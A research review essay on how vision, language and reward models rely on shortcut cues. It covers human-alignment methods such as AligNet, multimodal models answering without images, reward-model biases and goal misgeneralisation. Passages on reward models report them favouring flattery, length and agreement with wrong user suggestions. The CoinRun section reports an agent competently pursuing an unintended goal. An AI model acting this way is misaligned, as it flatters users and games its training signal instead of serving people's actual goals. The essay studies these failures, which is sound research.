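*Error consistency* measures whether two systems make mistakes on the same pictures. Some overlap is expected by chance. If the systems have accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share *c* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) of the pictures. Error consistency is then

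κ = (observed share − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

If two systems are each right on 80% of pictures, the agreement expected by chance, *c*, is 0.68. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people typically reach a κ of about 0.39. At 80% accuracy, this would mean they are both right or both wrong on about 80% of pictures. κ doesn't take into account which wrong answer each system gave. It also doesn't distinguish agreement due to a shared cue from agreement due to pictures that are hard whatever cue is used.

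Comparing the image regions that matter to people and to networks gives more direct evidence of which cues they use. In the ClickMe data set, people clicked on the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and researchers correlate maps of these clicks with maps of the regions that influence a network's answer. But a region can contain several cues. The colour and shape of a red circle are in the same place, so a network's map may look much the same whichever one it uses.

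Chang Ortega and colleagues changed several measures of human-likeness by altering only the training objective. They trained 11 versions of a network, from purely discriminative (predicting the label) to purely generative (modelling what the pictures themselves look like). On all six benchmarks, including error consistency, important regions and preference for shape, the most human-like version was a mixture, often a roughly equal one. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' complaint that discriminative learning lets a network stop at any cue that is enough to predict the label. But the benchmarks don't measure how many cues a model could lose before it fails, or show whether the mixed versions used more cues or different ones.

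### AligNet

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that making a model more human-like can make it more robust. They argue that image networks often represent close relations well, such as those between dog breeds, but broader ones poorly. One standard classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background.

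People's judgements could correct this, but collecting enough of them is expensive. Their method, AligNet, therefore uses a model of human judgement to generate more:

1. Fit a teacher to people's choices. The THINGS data set contains 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, covering pictures of 1,854 objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues took SigLIP, a large model trained to match images with text, and fitted a linear adjustment to its representations so that they reproduced these choices and people's estimated uncertainty. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Disagreement among people puts the ceiling at about 66.7%.
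2. Generate new judgements. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's representations, then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied a probability for each possible choice.
3. Train other models, the students, to give the same probabilities.

The probability that pictures *i* and *j* form the most similar pair depends on the three similarities *s* in the triplet:

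*p*<sub>ij</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>ij</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>ij</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>ik</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>jk</sub></sup>).

Similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student's loss is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a pair, plus a penalty for moving the student's weights far from their pretrained values. The student thus learns which picture was the odd one out and how close the decision was.

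Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this to vision transformers that had learned from labels, captions, image–text pairs or unlabelled pictures. They then collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On triplets of very different things, the models' agreement with the majority choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. A single person agreed with the others' majority choice 61.9% of the time.

To test robustness, they froze each student's representations and trained a new linear classifier on top:

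- With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten data sets. The largest gains included a 2.7-fold increase for one model on pictures of pets.
- On the four BREEDS benchmarks, where training and test pictures show different subgroups of the same class, accuracy improved for every type of model. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles.
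- On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

### What the human choices add

These gains could have causes other than human structure. AligNet also gives each student ten million extra training examples from a large, capable teacher, and may lead the student to use a broader set of cues.

A control experiment separates the effect of human judgements from that of the extra training. The preprint of the same title, by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), describes UnAligNet, a version that uses the same teacher and training procedure but leaves out the adjustment to human choices. UnAligNet kept most of the improvement in one-shot accuracy. The human-adjusted version did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and data set, and the difference was small but statistically significant.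 Most of the benefit for one-shot learning therefore came from the teacher's existing knowledge and the way the students learned from it, and human judgements added a little more.

When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students directly on the human choices in THINGS, without the intermediate steps, the students' one-shot accuracy on ImageNet almost always fell below that of the original model. These students also agreed less with people on THINGS than the AligNet students did, which suggests that they had overfitted to its 1,854 pictures.

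The human judgements may matter more on BREEDS. Some students overtook the teacher on one of the four benchmarks, and the teacher improved on all four after AligNet training. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as a hint that the gain came from the human judgements. BREEDS is also close to what networks learn from AligNet, which is to place animals near other animals. This helps them generalize from Dalmatians to poodles. A network trained on AligNet alone, with no pretraining, did about as well as pretrained students on two of the benchmarks and only slightly worse on the other two. Yet its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

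AligNet training produced smaller gains on other shifts. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images and by 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, but the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer model that started out stronger, gained little or nothing on such tests and sometimes lost accuracy. On ImageNet-A, pretraining mattered much more than AligNet. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with AligNet training scored 15.2%, while a network of the same design scored 37.4% after learning to fill in missing parts of images and 50% after learning from image–text pairs.

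AligNet works mainly on a network's later layers, which represent whole objects. Making the first layers resemble biological vision may protect against other changes to images. *Monkey upload* describes earlier studies that trained these layers to resemble V1, a part of the macaque brain that responds to edges and bars. Most of the studies reported more resistance to adversarial attacks and common corruptions.

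The best evidence about cues comes from comparing AligNet and UnAligNet on pairs of pictures from the same category. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose 200 pairs on which the two versions disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents were, ignoring superficial visual features. People's ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and −0.12 with UnAligNet's. Some of the pairs that UnAligNet separated differed in colour or style, such as a colour and a black-and-white photograph of the same kind of object.

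This suggests that the human choices changed *which* cues the students used, making them rely less on surface differences. It doesn't show whether the students could now lose more cues without failing, but a cue-suppression test on the original model, the UnAligNet student and the AligNet student could. If AligNet broadened cue use, its student should lose less accuracy than the other two whichever cue the test removes. If AligNet only replaced one cue with a better one, its student should still be vulnerable to losing the new cue.

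### Learning people's reasons

AligNet students learn to match people's choices. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, also tried to teach models the reasons for such choices. They started from an existing analysis of the THINGS choices, which describes each object by 66 properties, such as how metallic or valuable it is. For each triplet, they removed one property at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of the human choice changed. They treated the property with the largest effect as the reason, had a language model write an explanation based on it, and trained models that handle both text and images to produce the explanation before the answer.

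The models, from the Qwen3-VL family, became more human-like, but their results on general tests were mixed:

| Model size | Agreement with people, before → after | MMMU, before → after | MMBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 53.4% → 56.8% | 48.4% → 51.6% | 83.0% → 81.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.3% → 57.0% | 50.7% → 54.2% | 83.9% → 83.9% |
| 30 billion | 55.4% → 56.2% | 53.2% → 57.6% | 87.4% → 83.9% |

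MMMU contains expert-level questions with images, and MMBench tests a wide range of visual skills, but neither tests models under a distribution shift. E and colleagues describe the losses on MMBench, which ranged from 0.05 to 3.6 points, as a slight downside of alignment. But the training data combined 80,000 odd-one-out examples with 228,000 general examples, so either kind could have caused the gains or the losses.

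Because their method removes one property at a time, it can miss redundant reasons, such as a fork and a spoon both being metal and both being used for eating. It also trains the model on only one reason per triplet, which E and colleagues acknowledge simplifies the structure of human judgement. When they instead named the property in the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's prompt, its agreement with people fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, so naming the supposed main reason wasn't enough to reproduce people's choices.

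### Comparisons across existing models

Researchers can train a model towards human judgements and measure what changes, or they can compare existing models to see whether the more human-like ones do better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) took the second approach in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, comparing 491 vision models, and found a U-shaped relationship. Models whose representations were either very similar or very dissimilar to people's learned better from a few examples than models in between.

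Such a curve can arise, for example, when a model and a person answer yes-or-no questions about which things are alike. If they agree 90% of the time, each answer from one gives 0.53 bits of information about the other's. Disagreeing 90% of the time gives just as much, because a learner can reverse the answers, but agreeing half the time gives none. So making a model somewhat more human-like could make it worse at learning from few examples if it starts on the left side of the U.

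Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that the most human-like models were also more robust to natural adversarial images and to shifts between domains, which supports AligNet's approach. They conclude that human-likeness is often sufficient for this kind of robustness but not necessary. This doesn't show that human-likeness causes robustness, because models that resemble people may also have had better training data.

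Models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less human-like. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks and found that those more accurate on ImageNet tended to agree less with people about which regions of a picture mattered. The more accurate networks were apparently finding useful patterns where people don't look. This trade-off can be avoided, since a training method that rewarded agreement with people about these regions improved both agreement and accuracy. These results concern accuracy on ImageNet, so they don't show whether the patterns people ignore would remain useful if the data shifted.

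### Robust classifiers that disagree with people

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust models classify pictures as people do, which they should if human-like vision were the only way to be robust. The four ImageNet classifiers it tested had undergone adversarial training and still classified 42% to 62% of pictures correctly after an attacker altered every pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

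Ordinary photographs seldom make good classifiers disagree, so the experimenters built pictures that would. They took two classifiers, *f* and *g*, and gave each a different target category, such as lion for one and race car for the other. A search program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimise

−log *f*(*A*|*x*) − log *g*(*B*|*x*),

where *f*(*A*|*x*) is the probability that *f* gives category *A* for picture *x*. If each classifier gives its own target a probability of 0.99, the total is 0.02. If one of them gives its target only 0.01, the total is 4.6. The search produced 1,008 pictures that contained object-like forms, though some were ambiguous. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture.

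On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers matched people's choices only at chance level even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The two classifiers gave opposite answers to every picture, and a person could agree with only one of them, so the average agreement had to be near 50%. People could still have agreed with one classifier on most of the pictures where it disagreed with another. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, and none of the four real classifiers came close to that rate.

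Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures, which avoids this built-in limit. Their agreement with individual people averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between people. The more robust classifiers didn't agree with people more, but all 17 came from near the top of a robustness ranking, so there might be a relationship across a wider range.

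Adversarial training does make networks more like biological vision in some respects. For example, images designed to change an adversarially trained network's answer can also change people's. But the training constrains a classifier only on images very close to natural pictures, and the generated pictures were not that close. The result therefore shows that human-likeness and resistance to tiny pixel changes are different properties. These pictures don't test whether a model that still works when whole cues are removed would also draw its boundaries differently from people.

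### Errors under mild and severe distortion

A model can also make human-like errors in one setting and not in another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the errors of people and models on distorted pictures from 16 categories. Earlier comparisons often pooled different strengths of distortion, although a mild blur and a severe one may be very different tasks. Xu and colleagues instead grouped distortions by how much harder they made the task for people:

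Δ = (mean logit accuracy with distortion − mean logit accuracy without it)/*s*,

where the logit of an accuracy *a* is log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) and *s* is the standard deviation across undistorted conditions. If a distortion lowers accuracy from 95% to 80% and *s* is 0.4, then Δ is −3.9. This puts blur, noise and low contrast on one scale.

They divided the scale into four ranges and left out the most severe, where people were guessing. For the two middle ranges, mild and severe, they measured error consistency and how often a model and a person gave the same wrong answer. Then they divided each model's average score by the score for pairs of people.

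| Distortion | Models with the most human-like errors | Models with the least human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Under severe blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Vision transformers made the least human-like errors under mild distortion, though they were often at least as accurate as other networks. Only the vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, stayed near the top in error consistency with people under both mild and severe distortion. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

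One explanation that Xu and colleagues suggest is that shape and texture usually go together. A mild distortion leaves some of both, so a network that relies on texture can still succeed and fail on much the same pictures as a person who relies on shape. A severe distortion may remove fine texture and leave only coarse shape, so the network's successes and failures match the person's less closely. But the model families also differed in their training data, so architecture alone may not explain the change in ranking.

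These rankings are based on the pattern of errors, not the number. A network that still classified blurred pictures correctly where people failed would be more robust than people, but its error consistency with them would be low.

### Tasks where people's cues fall short

All the human data behind AligNet concern everyday objects, and the benefit seems to depend on how well the data cover a category. Agreement with people's similarity ratings improved for animals and cars, but not clearly for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because the THINGS dataset contains fewer concepts related to those categories. They also warn that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable.

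AligNet improved one-shot accuracy on pictures including aerial photographs of land use. This is not very surprising, since people can see from an ordinary colour photograph whether it shows a harbour or a car park. Many satellites also record near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect strongly and people can't see. A model that maps crops can use that light, but odd-one-out choices based on colour photographs contain no direct information about it.

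Medical images can hold cues that specialists have never noticed. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) describes a network trained on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time, although doctors hadn't thought that such photographs revealed a person's sex. Training it to group retinas as eye specialists do could weaken its use of a real cue. But an unfamiliar cue can also come from the camera or the clinic, like the metal token in the X-rays, and the only way to find out is to test the network on pictures from other cameras and clinics.

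## Narrow cue use in language models, reward models and agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which learn a single task from labelled pictures. Current systems first learn from enormous collections of text and images, and developers then train them to give answers that people prefer. An easy cue can still coincide with the right answer in that later training or in the tests that follow. Researchers look for such cues as they do in image classifiers, by removing a cue or making it point to a wrong answer.

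### From word overlap to missing nouns

Word overlap can mislead a model in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS to expose this. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives a typical pair: "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge".

Early language models did very badly on such pairs. *UNMASK* (2026) trained BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by crowd workers. BERT scored 84.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where high overlap suggests the wrong answer. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model to discount them raised the HANS score to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point. However, random guessing would get about half of the HANS pairs right, and the result varied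 widely between training runs.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested newer models by removing words that a reader would need. Suppose the second sentence of an MNLI pair is "The committee did not approve the budget". Removing the nouns leaves "The did not approve the", which tells a reader little, but "not" still suggests a contradiction because MNLI's writers often used negation to create one.

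They tested eight large language models and measured the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

*R* = 100 × (accuracy after removal − chance)/(original accuracy − chance).

With three possible answers, chance accuracy is 33.3%. OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on intact MNLI pairs and about 73% without nouns, which gives an *R* of 70. Its *R* was only 19 on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer such cues. All seven models that answered directly had a higher *R* on MNLI (36–70) than on ANLI (14–29). Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, had an *R* of 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI, but on a smaller sample.

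The models might simply have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore had two other language models write new pairs based on recent Wikipedia text, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives the range of *R* across models:

| Words left in the sentences | New pairs in MNLI's style | New pairs without its cues |
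|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The first row shows that models use the cues even in pairs they can't have seen. The advantage reverses in the second row, as expected if the cues are mostly in small words such as "not".

A model given half a sentence can only use what is left, so these scores show that the cues are often sufficient, but not that a model depends on them when it has the whole sentence. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact pairs that lacked the cues, so they could also answer without them.

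### Answering without the image

Models that accept images often do surprisingly well on questions about images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time questions from six general and medical collections, but left out the pictures or videos without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy.

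Detailed counts are available for three models and three collections: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). The last column gives accuracy with images on a "cleaned" set, which excludes every question that any of the three models got right without the image.

| Questions | Model | With images | Without images | Cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
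| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model with images but the least accurate without them, keeping only about half of its accuracy. The headline figure therefore describes some models better than others.

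The headline figure also includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them keeps two thirds of its accuracy while using no cue. Lucky guesses also affect the cleaning, which removed 77% of the MicroVQA questions, since three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49%. The cleaned set keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text, so any of them would score zero on it by ignoring the image and repeating its earlier answers.

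Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray collection. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the wording gives answers away, but weaker evidence about what the other models rely on, since they hadn't trained on this collection in the same way.

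Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, separated the contributions of the image, the question and the answer options. They tested 13 configurations of openly available models on six medical collections, then built a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts:

| What the models received | Six collections | Reduced-shortcut set |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
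| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

The 5.2% is far below chance, so the selection favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer. The set is useful for detecting dependence on text, but its scores aren't a fair estimate of medical ability.

Small edits to complete questions give more direct evidence. In 306 questions, the right option stood out because it was longer or more specific, so Wang and colleagues had a language model make the options more alike in length and specificity. The tested models still had the image and the question, but their accuracy fell by 6.6 points. They chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options slightly less often. Some of the edits may have made a wrong option more plausible as well as longer.

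A model can also score well by giving the answer that is usually right. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model outscored two models that were given the X-rays, by 4.6 and 10.1 points. The text-only model answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present. Three other multimodal models outscored it, so the images contained usable information.

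*ModaLens* (2026) corrects for this with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and on those whose answer is "no". The model in this test normally received an X-ray together with a written report:

| Input, besides the question | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Report and image | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| Report only | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Neither | 84.6% | 50.0% |
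| Image only | 77.3% | 47.9% |

Removing the image made little difference. When the report was removed instead, the model did no better with the image than by always answering "yes" (last row). Reading the report is a sensible way to answer, but this model could not fall back on the image if the report was missing.

An average can also hide the image's effect on individual questions. *JMed48k* (2026) tested 20 multimodal models on Japanese medical licensing questions. Removing the image changed whether the answer was right on 16.3% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

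### What a reward model rewards

Reward models help train other language models by scoring answers in place of a human judge. They learn from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If a reward model gives two answers the scores *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, the probability that people prefer the first is, under the usual formula, 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>). Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices, so anything that helps predict those choices can raise an answer's score.

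In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in a widely used set of training pairs. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model trained on these pairs can therefore learn that structure indicates quality without learning when a list is useful.

To isolate a cue, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to make it, for example, longer or vaguer, and then rewrite the result to undo the change. They paired these two rewrites so that both answers had been through the language model. They then compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. Across five cues (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. It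 was only about 15% for structure because people also liked the structured answers, so a reward model's preference for lists isn't necessarily an error.

They then retrained the reward models on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse. This lowered disagreement to 32.5%, with little change on a general test. *DynaCF* (2026) similarly keeps an answer's content fixed while moderating its formatting, length or tone, and records whether the model's preference flips.

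Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a maths problem and short and long versions of the right one. An older model favoured the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, were more likely to rank the wrong answer above the long right answer than above the short one.

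Fein and colleagues corrected this inside the model. They subtracted the average internal activation for short answers from the average for long ones, which gave a direction **p** (scaled to length 1) that represents length. They then removed that direction from each activation **h**:

**h**<sub>new</sub> = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**.

In the older model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on a general test fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

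The same method didn't work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues used only questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the "agreement" direction reduced this only with trade-offs, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Users are often right, so agreement with them is a useful cue that a correction can't simply remove.

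*Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows how a correction can shift errors to different cases instead of reducing them. It retrained a reward model to rely less on surface features and tested it on RM-Bench. In RM-Bench's easy pairs, the better answer also has the more elaborate style, while in the hard pairs the worse answer does.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
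| Original | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 66.5% |
| Corrected | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
| Corrected for length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 61.7% |

The main correction narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs from 46 points to 20 but didn't improve the average. The length-only version reversed the gap, as might happen if a classifier swapped "long means good" for "short means good". A developer who looked only at the hard pairs would have chosen the worst of the three models.

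In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to test how correcting a reward for length affects the language model that learns from it. The reward subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens (word pieces). With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed these problems.

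They interpret this as the training pressure moving from length to confidence, another cue that reward models favour. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, since leaving out "I'm not entirely sure" makes an answer shorter. Either way, correcting for length also changed how confident the answers sounded, which nobody had targeted.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always detect this. They construct four cases with identical test data. Depending on the language model being trained, the same correction succeeds, succeeds with side effects, shifts the bias or overcorrects. Testers can distinguish the cases by examining the language model's answers after training and measuring several cues at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting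 it.

### The coin and the end of the level

An agent that learns from reward can mistake a cue for its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that headed for the end of the level earned the same reward as one that headed for the coin.

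When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that relies on a bad cue may carry out a sequence of competent actions towards an outcome nobody wanted, rather than just giving a wrong answer as a classifier would.

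Collecting the coin doesn't show that the agent is pursuing it, since the coin may lie on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent collected 59.1% of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.5% for an agent that couldn't see coins. The agent that could see coins may have done slightly better because it died or got stuck less often, and it kept moving right after passing a coin.

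Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. If an agent that ignores coins hits about 55% of randomly placed ones by accident, always going right would have missed the coin in fewer than 1% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins placed elsewhere.

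Rare exceptions don't always have this effect. The CelebA network did badly on blond men even though it had trained on a few. This may be because a classifier can memorise a few exceptional photographs, whereas an agent that meets many different levels gains more from a general rule. The result also depended on the agent's task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

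In another maze the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. It followed colour over shape, like many of the image classifiers. But the training reward was consistent with both "reach something yellow" and "reach a line", so neither choice was wrong by that reward alone.

Using several cues helps a classifier cope when one is missing, but it helps less with goals. An agent that valued both the coin and the end of the level would still have to choose between them when they were in different places, and the right choice is the coin. CoinRun therefore supports the position that which cue a model uses matters more than how many it uses.

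### Values that arrive together

Alignment training could teach the wrong lesson in the same way. If the more honest answer in every training pair is also the more polite one, a model can fit the data by learning politeness instead of honesty. A clean test would be to train a model on such pairs and then give it cases where honesty and politeness conflict.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one value at a time, for 49 values. They then measured how each model's behaviour changed on 66 values, using scenarios where two values called for different actions. Training on one value often changed a model's behaviour on others.

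Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these side effects of training; its correlation with the measured change was 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activations when applying the values predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45.

This is only indirect evidence about competing cues, because Liu and colleagues didn't make two values coincide in training and then check which one the model had learned. A side effect on the second value could arise because the training answers also displayed that value, or because the model already represented the two values similarly. Training the same model on answers that match on the second value but differ on the first would help separate these explanations.

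Rewarding only the final answer can't settle such ambiguities. For example, Chang and Geng (2026) prove in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* that if a hidden factor influences both *X* and *Y*, a reward based only on those two can't rule out the false theory that *X* causes *Y*. They also report that six language models, tested on 1,360 causal questions, mistook correlation for causation in 0.9–17.3% of responses. Those rates almost exactly match the models' error rates, so we can't tell from them how many correct answers rested on the same mistake.

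### Whether pretraining has solved the problem

Broad pretraining might teach a model to use several cues and cope when one is missing, because text and images from much of the web contain most cues both together and apart. Some evidence supports this. Language models answered sentence pairs correctly when the usual cues were absent, and CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, coped with the loss of single visual cues almost as well as people did.

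But a model that has a second way to reach the answer may still follow an easier cue to a different one. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were built on pretrained language models and ranked the right answer first when the user made no suggestion, but a wrong suggestion often changed the ranking. Similarly, the Waterbirds network could recognise the birds but followed a misleading background.

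Pretraining can also leave a gap in a specialised field. The X-ray model in *ModaLens* had no usable alternative to the report, at least on the questions tested. The CoinRun agents aren't evidence for or against the objection, because they learned the game without such pretraining.

On the edited medical questions, most of the models' answers didn't depend on the length of the options, but some did, which gives some idea of how large the remaining problem is. For language, the most useful missing test would give current models complete sentence pairs in which the familiar cues point to the wrong answer, and matched pairs in which they point to the right one. Removing nouns can't replace this test, because it takes away the evidence that a model with another way to find the answer would need.

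## Whether oversight should reward redundant, human-like cue use

Developers influence which cues a model uses through the way they train it. Hospitals, companies and regulators can do so through the tests they require before they approve it. They could adopt any of five policies:

- Outcomes only: reward correct answers, however the model reaches them.
- Cue loss: require the model to stay accurate when testers remove any one cue.
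- Matched explanations: train the model so that explanations of its decisions agree with human ones.
- Barred cues: penalise only the cues that people know to be unstable or unacceptable.
- Choice of models: train several models that use different cues, and let people choose.

Only the cue-loss policy rewards redundancy directly, and only the matched-explanations policy rewards similarity to people.

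### An X-ray classifier with three cues

A network that has to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could use the appearance of the lesion, a marker that reveals the hospital, or the patient's position.

The hospital marker comes from a real case, the pneumonia network that could recognise hospitals by a metal token. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

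A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC here is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia is ranked above a random patient without it. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so much of its apparent skill came from telling the two hospitals apart.

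Another network identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. The tokens that label the patient's left or right side were strong evidence of the hospital, but many other parts of the image also helped identify it. Zech and colleagues then sampled groups of patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The pneumonia network did better on X-rays from those two hospitals when pneumonia was about ten times as common at one as at the other than when the rates were equal, but it didn't improve on X-rays from Indiana.

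Position can be a cue because staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the beam entering from the front instead of the back. A network can detect this easily. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* reports an AUC of 1.00 for telling the two views apart. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists position among the known shortcuts in detecting COVID-19. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem with fractures.

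The numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative. Half the patients have pneumonia, and the three cues err independently. At the training hospitals, the lesion cue is right for 85% of patients, the marker for 90% and position for 80%. At a new hospital, the lesion cue is as good as before, but the marker and position carry no information. Three of the candidate models use one cue each, and the fourth takes a majority vote of the three cues. If a cue is missing and the other two disagree, the fourth model picks an answer at random.

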